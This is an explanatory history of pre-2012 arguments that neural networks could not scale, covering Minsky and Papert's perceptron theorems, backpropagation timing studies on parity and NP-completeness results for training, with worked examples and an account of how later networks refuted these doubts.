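# Pre-2012 technical arguments that neural networks could not scale, and what refuted them

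## Networks, training and the doubts about scale before 2012

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for it. Training adjusts a large set of numbers that determine the program's behaviour until it gives mostly right answers. Such networks now recognise images, transcribe speech and write text, but between 1969 and 2012 many researchers doubted, on technical grounds, that they would ever cope with large problems. Some researchers had proved theorems about what certain networks cannot compute, or about how long training can take. Others had found in experiments that training failed as the problems grew.

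A *ceiling argument* is a technical argument that a method cannot get beyond some level of performance or size. Critics made several against neural networks. They argued that the simplest networks could not combine information from the whole input, that training time would grow too quickly, and that training would get stuck in poor solutions or lose its signal as it passed through the layers. They also argued that no dataset would be large enough to set so many parameters and that no machine could hold all the connections.

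Interest in neural networks came in waves. In 1958 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable numbers, called weights. According to the historian Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Rosenblatt's machine linked a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 weights. Enthusiasm faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of the perceptron's limits in 1969. It returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a practical way to train networks with more than one layer. By 1996 commercial machines were reading cheques with networks from Bell Labs, but in the following years most machine-learning researchers turned to other methods. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet contest in classifying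 photographs by a margin that changed the direction of the field.

### How a network computes and learns

The basic element of a neural network is the unit, or neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.5, the sum is 0.5. Before 2012 the fixed function was usually an S-shaped curve such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1 and turns 0.5 into about 0.46. Without the curve, a second layer would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

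Units sit in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called *hidden* layers, and a network's *depth* is its number of layers of weights. The number of weights (also known as parameters or connections) grows quickly. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, used networks with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit has 20 weights plus a bias, which is a weight on a constant input of 1, and the output unit has 10 weights plus a bias, for a total of 21 × 10 + 11 = 221. With 50 hidden units, the total is 1,101. They noted that speech researchers, at the upper end of the period's practice, had used networks with up to 1.5 million weights.

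Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers. For example, a unit might have one input x, one weight w and no squashing curve, so that its output is w × x. If x is 2, w is 1 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a small increase in w lowers the error. *Gradient descent* moves each weight a little way against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. A second step lowers the error to about 2.07, and further steps move w towards 3, where the error is zero.

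This error curve has a single lowest point, and small enough steps always lead there. With hidden layers, the error can have many dips, and gradient descent may stop in a *local minimum*, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a better setting exists.

A weight in an early layer is harder to adjust, because it affects the output only through everything that comes after it. *Backpropagation* finds the slopes for all the weights in one sweep from the output back to the input, using the chain rule of calculus. Consider an input of 1, a weight of 0.5 leading to a single hidden tanh unit, and a weight of 1 leading from there to an output unit without a curve. The hidden unit gives 0.46 and so does the output. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.289. The backward sweep then goes as follows:

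- At the output, the slope of the error is 2 × (0.46 − 1) = −1.08.
- For the second weight, multiply this by the weight's input, 0.46, which gives −0.50.
- For the first weight, multiply −1.08 by the second weight (1), by the slope of the tanh curve at that point (0.79) and by the input (1), which gives −0.85.

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.585 and 1.050, and the error drops to 0.201. The same method works for any number of layers. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, writes it as b(k) = w(k+1)ᵀ S′ b(k+1), where b(k) is the error signal at layer k, w(k+1) holds the weights between that layer and the next, and S′ is the slope of the squashing curve in the next layer. The raised T means that the weights apply in the backward direction. Each extra layer adds another multiplication, and the effect of many such multiplications on the signal became one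 of the main worries about deep networks.

The goal of training is good *generalisation*, meaning performance on examples that were not used in training. *Overfitting* is fitting the training examples closely while doing badly on new ones. For example, a digit reader that gets 990 of its 1,000 training images right but only 900 of 1,000 new ones has a training error of 1% and a test error of 10%. More training examples usually improve generalisation. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt measured this in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) on MNIST, a benchmark with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Their network with 800 hidden units had a test error of 1.6% when trained on the original images, and the same kind of network had an error of 0.7% when they added slightly warped copies of those images.

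### What researchers believed between 1990 and 2012

The best-known accounts of the doubts come from the people who overcame them. In a 2012 lecture, Hinton said that by the late 1990s most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, although psychologists still used it for their models and companies used it to detect credit card fraud. With few exceptions, researchers could not get networks with several hidden layers to do anything impressive. Support vector machines, a rival method that learns a single layer of weights on top of fixed features, took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

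Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton tell a similar story in the prologue they added in 2017 to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their paper on the competition entry. They recall that around the time of their win, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who had built the digit-reading networks at Bell Labs, on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most vision researchers believed such a system needed careful design by hand, and assumed that no network would ever learn to classify natural images from labelled examples alone.

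Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that he had been "one of those skeptics" and had told Hinton to produce results on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that an artificial intelligence course he took at Princeton in 2008 left him with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

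These recollections need some care. Hinton and his colleagues won the argument, and they look better in a history where the experts were simply blind. Malik was on the losing side, but he wrote five years later, after changing his mind. Others remember a more mixed picture. Haigh points out that computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw neural networks as new and exciting. As a student in 1994 he helped write a profile of the artificial intelligence group at Manchester University, whose professor counted neural nets among the field's few "islands of success". He agrees, though, that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

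Pioneers of neural networks disagree about how neglected the field was before 2012. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image) until 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own group worked on neural networks throughout, disputes this in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, citing contests that such networks won in 2011. In his more measured survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), he writes that support vector machines and other non-neural methods dominated many practical applications in the decade around 2000, but that networks still did better in certain domains.

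Documents from the time are better evidence because they were written before the outcome was known. Malik repeats an inside joke that the phrase "neural networks" in a title predicted rejection at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Simard and colleagues reported in 2003 that the conference's organisers had pointed out a negative correlation between the phrase and acceptance in 2000, along with positive correlations for support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods. They do not give the size of the effect, and researchers choose titles by fashion as well as judgement, so the finding is good evidence that neural networks had low standing but weak evidence of why. As a reason, they mention a perception that training required "arcane black magic". Their convolutional network, trained without such tricks, had a test error of 0.4% on MNIST, the lowest known at the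 time.

Vapnik's book is a more useful source for the technical case. It lists three problems with neural networks. The error has many local minima, and which one training reaches depends on the initial weights, which people chose by rules of thumb. Convergence is slow. The squashing curve has a scaling factor that trades accuracy against speed, and there is only empirical advice on how to set it. He concludes that neural networks are "not well-controlled learning machines", but concedes that they show good results in many practical applications. Vapnik was hardly neutral. He was the main inventor of support vector machines, and in 1995 he had bet that nobody would be using large backpropagation networks by 2005. His complaint was that nobody could guarantee when networks would work, whereas training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one.

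Lawrence and colleagues collected four statements that they said occurred often in the neural network literature. Three described local minima as rare or harmless, and the fourth was a warning against using a network with more parameters than data points. They also quoted the statistician Leo Breiman, who complained that almost none of the neural network people seemed to worry about local minima. So in 1996 the people who trained networks were not much troubled by local minima, the objection that troubled outsiders most, but they commonly worried about having too many parameters.

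The preference for guarantees lasted, and in 2007 LeCun argued against it in a talk titled *Who is afraid of nonconvex loss functions?*, which included a slide headed "Convexity is overrated". Supporters of kernel methods, which include support vector machines, could cite theorems that these shallow methods can learn anything. LeCun (2007) accepted the theorems but replied that they "say nothing" about efficiency, meaning how large a shallow system would have to be for a task such as vision.

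### The form of a ceiling argument

LeCun's reply separates a theorem from the use people make of it, and the same separation works for the arguments against neural networks. Each argument consists of a proven or measured result, a *linking premise* that extends it to large practical networks, and a conclusion about what such networks will never do. The linking premise often goes unstated and is usually the weakest part.

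Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1995) that, for a single unit with an S-shaped activation function and squared error, the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Concluding from this that large networks will train badly requires assuming both that gradient descent will end up in one of the bad minima and that this minimum will be much worse than the best setting of the weights. The number of minima supports neither assumption, because it does not establish how poor the typical minimum is or where training from random weights tends to finish.

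An argument of this form can be refuted in different ways. In rare cases the theorem was false because its proof contained an error, but most of the theorems in this history still stand. More often the linking premise was false. The rule about parameters and data points assumed that the number of weights determines how well a network generalises. Lawrence and colleagues already had a counterexample in 1996, a face recognition network that had 364 times more parameters than training points and generalised better than smaller networks.

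A claim may also have been accurate for the methods, data and computers of its day and wrong only as a permanent verdict. In the 1980s, networks with many layers were very difficult to train. Krizhevsky and his co-authors accept that observation but reject the inference many researchers drew from it, that learning a deep network from random initial weights was simply too hard. In their view, such networks needed far more labelled data and computation. The readers of a result can be more at fault than the people who published it. In Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, Hinton recalls that people wrongly took Minsky and Papert's 1969 book to have dismissed neural networks altogether.

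Neural networks were shown to work at scale well before anyone could explain why the objections to them were wrong. Malik was in the audience when the ImageNet result was presented in 2012. He remembers that everyone was impressed, but that people still raised the old objection that gradient descent finds only local minima, with no guarantee that they are good ones. Sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to investigate, and within a year or two they had strong evidence that the method worked on other tasks and for other researchers. In 2017 Malik still knew of no convincing theoretical proof, and he was content to leave the explanation to the theoreticians.

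## Minsky and Papert on the order of a predicate

The oldest of the arguments that neural networks could not scale also has the most solid mathematics. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, published in 1969 and reissued in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue, proves theorems about networks with one layer of adjustable weights. These theorems still stand, but the epilogue's conjecture about networks with several layers has fared badly.

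### A perceptron with fixed features

The perceptron in the book takes a grid of black and white squares as input and outputs the answer to a yes-or-no question about the picture. Such a question is called a *predicate*. Examples are "Is the number of black squares odd?" and "Is the figure connected?", meaning all in one piece.

Each of the machine's features takes some of the squares as input and outputs 1 or 0. The machine answers yes if the weighted sum of these outputs exceeds a threshold, that is, if α₁φ₁(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ, where X is the picture, the φs are the features, the αs are the weights and θ is the threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold. The designer fixes the features beforehand, often by choosing them at random.

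Some limit on the features is necessary, because otherwise a single feature could depend on the whole picture and compute the answer by itself. Minsky and Papert studied several limits. In a *diameter-limited* perceptron, each feature depends only on squares within a fixed distance of one another. In an *order-restricted* perceptron, each feature depends on at most a fixed number of squares, which can be anywhere in the picture. The *order* of a predicate is the smallest such number for which some perceptron can compute it.

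"At least five black squares" has order 1 because a machine can give every square a weight of 1 and set the threshold just below 5. "The two squares differ in colour" (exclusive or, or XOR) has order 2. Suppose features that each depend on a single square were enough, with weights a and b and threshold θ. Two white squares must give a no, so θ is at least 0. One black square must give a yes, so a and b each exceed θ. Then a + b also exceeds θ, and the machine wrongly outputs yes for two black squares. With a = b = 1 and θ = 0, adding a feature that detects when both squares are black, with a weight of −2, fixes this.

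In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), Minsky and Papert showed that "exactly M black squares" has order 2 however large the picture is, because weights on single squares and pairs can make the total equal −(n − M)², where n is the number of black squares. This is zero when n equals M and negative otherwise. Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure is not convex if two of its points have a white point midway between them, and a single feature can check all three points.

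### The four figures

No diameter-limited perceptron can decide whether a figure is connected, even though connectedness seems no harder than convexity. The proof needs only four figures, which can be drawn as three long parallel bars with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one.

| Figure | Link at the left end | Link at the right end | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
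| X₀₀ | top and middle | top and middle | no, the bottom bar is loose |
| X₁₀ | middle and bottom | top and middle | yes |
| X₀₁ | top and middle | middle and bottom | yes |
| X₁₁ | middle and bottom | middle and bottom | no, the top bar is loose |

Make the bars several times longer than the diameter that a feature can cover. Then every feature belongs to one of three groups: those that see the left end, those that see the right end and those that see neither. The argument goes as follows:

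- X₀₀ is not connected, so its total must not exceed the threshold.
- Moving the left link turns X₀₀ into X₁₀, which is connected. Only the left group sees a difference, so its contribution must rise by enough to push the total over the threshold.
- Moving the right link instead turns X₀₀ into X₀₁, so the contribution of the right group must also rise by enough.
- Moving both links gives X₁₁. Each group sees exactly what it saw before, so both rises happen together and the total is higher still. The machine answers yes, which is wrong.

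For example, if the threshold is 0, X₀₀ scores −1, and the changes on the left and right add 3 and 2, then the left change alone gives a score of 2, the right change alone gives 1, and X₁₁, which has both, scores 4. The proof doesn't depend on training, the number of features or the values of the weights, so neither more examples nor a bigger machine of the same kind would help.

This argument does not rule out features that depend on widely separated squares, since one such feature could cover both ends at once. Minsky and Papert therefore proved a stronger result, that connectedness has no finite order. They took a picture with 2m + 1 rows and made all the odd-numbered rows black. The figure is connected only if each of the m even-numbered rows contains at least one black square. If each row has 4m² squares, this predicate has order m, so the order of connectedness rises without limit as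 the picture grows. They add that on a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose edges wrap around, some features must each depend on many hundreds of squares.

A serial computer can do the same task easily. The 1967 paper describes a machine that traces the boundaries of the figure one step at a time and needs a working memory of little more than 2 log₂|R| symbols, where |R| is the number of squares, or about 27 symbols for a 100-by-100 grid. Each step depends on what the machine has just found, whereas a perceptron computes all its features independently and then adds up the evidence. So the dispute over connectedness was about the order in which a machine computes as well as its size.

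### Parity and the size of the weights

Parity, which is true when the number of black squares is odd, is the worst case. Its order equals the number of squares in the picture, so at least one feature must depend on every square.

The proof uses the fact that rearranging the squares does not change parity. If a perceptron computes parity, so does the machine that adds up its totals over every possible rearrangement of the squares. By symmetry, the combined total depends only on n, the number of black squares. If no feature looks at more than k squares, this total is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. As n goes from 0 to |R|, the right answer switches between no and yes |R| times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold |R| times. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so k must be at least |R|.

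Even a machine with all the necessary features may need very large weights. The simplest features are *masks*, each of which outputs 1 if all the squares in a particular set are black. Masks compute parity if the weight is 1 for single squares, −2 for pairs, 4 for triples, −8 for sets of four and so on. With three black squares the total is 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, and with two it is 2 − 2 = 0. For any choice of weights that makes the total at least 1 for odd pictures and at most 0 for even ones, a mask with j squares needs a weight of size 2ʲ⁻¹ or more. A picture with 20 squares needs 1,048,575 masks, and the largest weight is at least 524,288. According to Minsky and Papert, storing the weights takes more memory than storing a list of all the odd pictures.

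This result weakened the most encouraging finding about perceptrons, Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, which guarantees that training will eventually find the right weights if they exist. The book calls the guarantee vacuous on its own, since a machine with a finite number of settings could also find the right one by trying them all. It adds that for some geometric tasks, training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

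### A second layer of weights

These results apply to machines whose designer fixes the features in advance and limits their inputs. Minsky and Papert knew that relaxing these limits changes what the machines can compute. Their 1967 paper discusses a design by the physicist Augusto Gamba in which each feature may depend on every square but must itself be a perceptron of order 1. Today this would be called a network with one hidden layer.

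Such a network can compute parity with one hidden unit per square. The first hidden unit responds if there is at least one black square, the second if there are at least two, and so on, and their output weights alternate between 1 and −1, starting with 1. With three black squares, three units respond and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four, the total is 0. For 20 squares, the network needs 20 hidden units with output weights of 1 or −1, whereas the masks needed over a million weights of up to half a million. Minsky and Papert therefore already knew that a second layer removed the best-known limitation in their book. However, they stated that a Gamba machine would still need an exponentially growing number of units to compute connectedness.

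More layers help with connectedness too. A network can mark one black square, spread the mark to neighbouring black squares with each further layer, and then check whether any black square remains unmarked. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a winding figure may need thousands of layers. These layers take the place of the serial machine's steps, which supports Minsky and Papert's point that connectedness is hard to compute in one parallel sweep.

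In 1969 nobody had a practical way to train hidden layers, and Minsky and Papert wrote little about them in *Perceptrons*. In the final chapter they give their intuitive judgement that the extension to several layers is "sterile", and they call confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. A hasty reader could easily mistake this judgement for one of the book's theorems.

In a 1970 review quoted in *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), H. D. Block objected that Minsky and Papert's book studied "a severely limited class of machines". He also doubted that parity and connectedness were fair tests, since people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This objection has some merit, because a machine that fails at parity may still read handwriting well, and the theorems do not establish how many useful tasks have a high order.

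### The epilogue of 1988

By 1988 backpropagation could train hidden layers, and the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* by Rumelhart, James McClelland and their group had made neural networks popular again. Minsky and Papert responded in the epilogue with an argument about scaling, but gave no new theorem of the kind they had proved for perceptrons.

Minsky and Papert argued that the lessons of *Perceptrons* carried over to the new networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) argued that because the theorems show what can go wrong in a simple network, people who build a more complicated one should show that it avoids the same trouble before they make confident claims. His example was a small network from *Parallel Distributed Processing* that needed 2,232 repetitions, each with one of the four possible inputs, to learn XOR. Papert saw XOR as two easy tasks, saying yes to one-zero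 and yes to zero-one, which become much harder when one network must learn both. *Perceptrons* includes a theorem about this kind of difficulty, which shows that two predicates can each have order 1 while the order of the predicate "both are true" grows without limit.

The epilogue also described backpropagation as a form of hill-climbing, in which the program repeatedly finds and makes a small change that improves the result. Minsky and Papert expected hill-climbing to work on small problems and to deteriorate as networks grew. The 1969 introduction had reported a similar pattern in experiments by perhaps as many as a hundred groups. Their perceptrons and related machines usually did well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and increasing the size and running time seldom helped much.

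Minsky and Papert also expected that on large problems, sampling noise would mask the slope of the error, which the weights were supposed to follow. A program that learns XOR can cycle through all four input patterns and compute this slope exactly. Each additional input doubles the number of possible patterns, so a program with a hundred inputs can only use a sample of them, and the slope it computes differs from the true one by a random amount.

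Minsky and Papert concluded that researchers should divide the work among many small networks and study how to organise them, rather than scale up a single uniform network. Their "research conjecture" about the methods for improving hill-climbing was that "no such procedures will work very well on large-scale nets", except on problems that turn out to be "of low order in some appropriate sense".

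Papert was blunter in his essay. He wrote that networks, like programs that search by brute force, "scale very badly", and that recent theories might rest on quicksand because all their examples were toy-sized. He claimed that the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970. He had a point about the examples, but their small size was not evidence that large networks would fail. In 1988 neither side had trained a network of the size that the conjecture was about, and the inference from perceptrons to such networks was unproved.

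### Learned features, random samples and large uniform networks

The perceptron theorems would carry over only if the features stayed fixed and each depended on a small part of the picture. In a deep network, training shapes the features, and a unit in a later layer can depend on far more of the picture than a unit in the first. If every unit takes input from a window three squares wide in the layer below, a unit in the tenth layer depends on a region 21 squares wide. Units in the last layers can depend on the whole picture, so neither the diameter nor the order of the features stays fixed as layers are added.

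However, gradient descent may not find the right weights even when a network can represent a predicate. Parity is the standard example. A network with 20 hidden units can compute it for 20 inputs, but training time rises steeply as inputs are added.

The noise argument holds for parity but not in general. If the slopes for individual examples scatter around the true slope with a standard deviation s, the average over n random examples has a standard deviation of s/√n. Averaging 100 examples therefore cuts the noise to a tenth. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, just as a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used 128 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels for each training step. Even in pure black and white, there are 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible images of this size, so they trained on a negligible fraction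 of them.

Noise hides the true slope only if the slope is small by comparison. In a photograph, an edge or a patch of fur is some evidence for the right answer on its own, and the slope reflects that evidence. In parity, no group of inputs gives any evidence about the answer unless the group is complete, so the slope is close to zero almost everywhere and the noise hides it. A commenter on LessWrong's *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* points out that parity has been proven difficult for methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, without any unproven assumptions about computation. Minsky and Papert had identified a real obstacle, but they expected it on large problems in general.

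The premise that hill-climbing deteriorates with size still had some support when neural networks broke through. In *Big Neural Networks Waste Capacity* (2013), Dauphin and Bengio trained networks of increasing size on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and found that additional units reduced the training error less and less. They suspected that gradient descent was the cause. They also cited a 2011 comparison in which K-means clustering, a much simpler method, used additional capacity better than neural networks did. These results came from particular networks and training methods, and later networks did not have the same weakness.

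The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 already had about 60 million weights, and its makers trained it as a whole by gradient descent. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights in 96 layers of the same design. It was one large network, trained on random batches of text, and it outperformed its smaller versions on most tasks. Under the conjecture, a network very similar to this should not have worked well.

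Minsky and Papert could point to the exception and say that recognising objects and predicting text may be problems of low order in some appropriate sense. But they never defined that sense, and if every success counts as proof that a problem was of low order, no result can count against the conjecture. Under the definition they did give, the exception is unlikely to cover photographs. Asking whether a picture contains a dog amounts to asking whether there is a dog in this place, or in that place, and so on, and they had proved that joining just two predicates of order 1 with "or" can produce one of unlimited order. Nobody has computed the order of "contains a dog", so this is a reason for doubt and not a proof.

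Their claim in the 1969 introduction that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure" has held up better. The 2012 network had some prior structure, since its designers made its first layers convolutional, which suits photographs. But large networks have turned out to need much less structure than the division into many separate small networks that the epilogue recommended.

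### How people read the book

To people who thought that multilayer networks had refuted the book, Minsky later replied that nobody had refuted any of its theorems. This is true, and it answers anyone who claims that the mathematics was wrong. It does not apply to the 1988 conjecture, which was not a theorem.

Papert described the misreading as a fairy tale in the 1988 essay. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has two daughters, one who builds models from neural networks and one who builds them from computer programs. The second wants the US Defense Department's research money and sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill the first. They bring back a heart as proof, but it is a pig's heart. Papert meant that people took the book to have shown that neural networks were finished, when it had shown only the limits of one-layer networks.

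Papert blamed the culture of the field, in which researchers wanted a universal mechanism and therefore read a study of what perceptrons are good for as a judgment of their overall worth. He said that more than half of *Perceptrons* reports things that perceptrons can do. He also admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and said that part of the motive was to stop money and effort from going into misleading applications.

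*Perceptrons* (1969) supports Papert only in part. He and Minsky warn readers not to conclude that they oppose machines that learn, and they recommend perceptrons for tasks of suitably low order. But they also dismiss most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and describe a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception about holistic machines. Together with the remark about sterility, these passages gave readers good reason to expect little from larger networks. In 1988 Papert complained that connectionists had failed to read the book as a warning about scaling. He therefore rejected the claim that it had declared networks dead, but kept the claim that they would not scale.

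The book's role in the field's decline is disputed. Liu, in *Yuxi on the Wired*, attributes the decline to technical limits to scaling in the 1960s and the revival to backpropagation. Bottou, a deep learning researcher who wrote the *Foreword* (2017) to the latest reissue, thinks that whether the book killed perceptron research is the wrong question. He would rather know what Minsky and Papert had understood that neural network research lacked in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and he thinks deep learning probably lacks it too.

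## Learning time, parity and NP-complete training

In their 1988 epilogue, Minsky and Papert predicted that hill-climbing would deteriorate on large problems, but they gave no timings. Other researchers were already measuring how quickly training time grows with problem size, or proving that finding the right weights can be very hard even for a network of three units. A network with a hidden layer can represent parity, but finding the weights may take too long to be useful.

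### Timing backpropagation on parity

In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning* (1988), Tesauro and Janssens chose parity because it has the highest possible order. For each number of inputs n from 2 to 8, they built a network with n inputs, 2n hidden units and one output. Half as many hidden units would have been enough, but they expected the extra units to reduce the problem of local minima. They cycled through all 2ⁿ input patterns, adjusting the weights after each one, until every output was within 0.1 of the right answer. They counted any run that had not reached this point by a cutoff time as stuck in a local minimum.

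Settings that suit two inputs may be poor for six, so at each size they searched for the step size, initial weights and momentum (the share of the previous step that carries over into the next) that gave the fastest training. The best step size fell from 30 for two inputs to 3 for six. Training times varied by orders of magnitude between runs. For up to five inputs, they did 10,000 runs with every combination of settings. They averaged the runs' speeds rather than their times, so that a run that got stuck counted as a speed of zero.

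| Inputs | Possible patterns | Average number of patterns presented | Passes through all the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 95 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 265 | 33 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,200 | 75 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,100 | 130 |
| 6 | 64 | 20,000 | 310 |
| 7 | 128 | 100,000 | 800 |
| 8 | 256 | 500,000 | 2,000 |

They did not tune the settings for seven and eight inputs, and they estimated that those two training times could be off by up to 50%. Training time grew faster than the number of patterns because each pattern also needed more repetitions. For n inputs, the time was between 4 and 8 times 4ⁿ at every size, so it roughly quadrupled with each added input. At that rate, 20 inputs would take more than five trillion pattern presentations. Quickprop, a faster variant of backpropagation, needed only about 172 passes through the patterns for eight inputs, but the number of passes also nearly doubled with each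 added input.

Tesauro and Janssens called their evidence for the 4ⁿ rule suggestive but "by no means conclusive". They acknowledged that eight inputs is a small number to extrapolate from and that requiring perfect answers may have made the growth worse, though they guessed it would stay exponential under a laxer standard. They concluded that backpropagation, and probably every other known way of training networks from labelled examples, "should be used only for learning of low-order computations".

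How much this rules out depends on the meaning of order. They described it informally as the smallest number of inputs that give at least partial information about the answer, which differs from the definition in *Perceptrons*. For example, the question "Are most squares black in the left half of the picture, and also in the right half?" has an order in Minsky and Papert's sense that grows without limit as the picture grows. In the informal sense its order is 1, because a single black square is some evidence for a yes. The informal sense matters more for gradient descent, which can follow partial evidence. Photographs contain such evidence, so a warning about high-order problems need not apply to them.

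Tesauro's companion study, *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, covered parity on 32 inputs, which has too many patterns to present them all. Tesauro measured how long a network took to learn a fixed set of examples. Training time followed a power law in the size of the set while the set was small, then diverged at a critical size. The task required the network to memorise individual answers rather than learn the parity rule.

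### The meaning of NP-complete

Timing one algorithm does not show whether a better one would be fast. Computational complexity theory can address all algorithms at once. It counts a method as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is called polynomial time. On a problem of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰.

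NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid can be painstaking, but checking a completed one takes seconds (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). An *NP-complete* problem is one of the hardest in NP, because an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody had proved this by the end of November 2026.

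To show that a new problem is NP-complete, a researcher translates each case of a known NP-complete problem into a case of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one too. The researcher must also show that solutions to the new problem are quick to check. This is clear for neural networks, since anyone can check a set of weights by running the examples through the network.

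### What Judd and Blum and Rivest proved

In Stephen Judd's version of the training problem, the layout of a network's units and connections is fixed, and the task is to decide whether any setting of the units makes the network answer every example in a list correctly. Judd (1988) proved this NP-complete in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning* and concluded that learning in networks "has no efficient general solution". According to Honavar (1992), in *Book Review*, on Judd's 1990 book on the subject, the problem stays NP-complete when the network has only two layers with at most three inputs per unit, when there are at most three examples, and when the network needs to get only 67% of the examples right.

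Judd's networks had irregular connections and a number of hidden units that grew with the number of inputs. In 1988, Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* showed that simpler networks can also be hard to train. Their network has n inputs that are 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit a given set of examples is NP-complete for this network, even when the number of examples is only proportional to n.

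Their proof starts from set splitting, a problem that László Lovász had proved NP-complete. Given some objects and a list of groups of these objects, the task is to colour every object red or blue so that no group is all one colour. In Blum and Rivest's example there are three objects, and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The translation gives the network one input per object and the following examples:

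- The input with no objects, 000, should get a yes.
- Each object alone, 100, 010 and 001, should get a no.
- Each group, 110 and 011, should get a yes.

Suppose the output unit answers no whenever at least one hidden unit switches on. If a colouring exists, the weights are easy to write down. In this example, objects 1 and 3 are red and object 2 is blue. The first hidden unit has a weight of 1 for red objects and −3 for blue ones, the second has the reverse, and both have a threshold of ½. A red object alone switches on the first unit, and a blue object alone switches on the second. Each group contains one red and one blue object, so its sum is 1 − 3 = −2 in both units and neither switches on.

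The translation also works backwards. Weights that fit the examples give a colouring in which an object is red if it switches on the first hidden unit when it appears alone, and blue otherwise. If a group were all red, the weight of each of its objects would exceed the first unit's threshold. That threshold is at least zero, because the empty input must not switch the unit on, so the sum of the weights would exceed it too. The network would then output no for the group instead of yes. The same reasoning rules out an all-blue group, so the colouring is a valid solution.

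The output unit could combine the hidden units in some other way, so Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples that only the intended arrangement can fit. Any fast and reliable method for training the three units would therefore also solve the set-splitting problem quickly.

Blum and Rivest expected their theorem to extend to units with smooth S-shaped activation functions but did not prove it. Judd's proof for his own networks already covered such units. *Loading Deep Networks Is Hard* showed that adding layers in a regular pattern does not make the problem easy either.

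### The worst case and the fixed network

These theorems counted against large networks only under two assumptions. The first is that practical problems resemble the worst case. An NP-complete problem can have many easy cases, and the theorem guarantees only that every efficient method fails on some cases. Hard training examples can be built by encoding a difficult set-splitting problem in them, but photographs of cats are not made that way. Honavar noted that Judd's measure of difficulty ignored regularities in the data, such as similar inputs having similar answers, and that the results did not rule out efficient training for particular combinations of data and network.

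Judd later studied networks that are a few layers deep but can be extended sideways without limit, in *Constant-Time Loading of Shallow 1-Dimensional Networks*. In the worst case, their training time grows in proportion to the width. For tasks drawn at random, with one processor per output, the expected time does not depend on the width. This family was already among the easier ones, and the analysis assumed noise-free data, so the result leaves the NP-completeness theorem intact, but it shows that worst-case training time can be a poor guide to typical training time.

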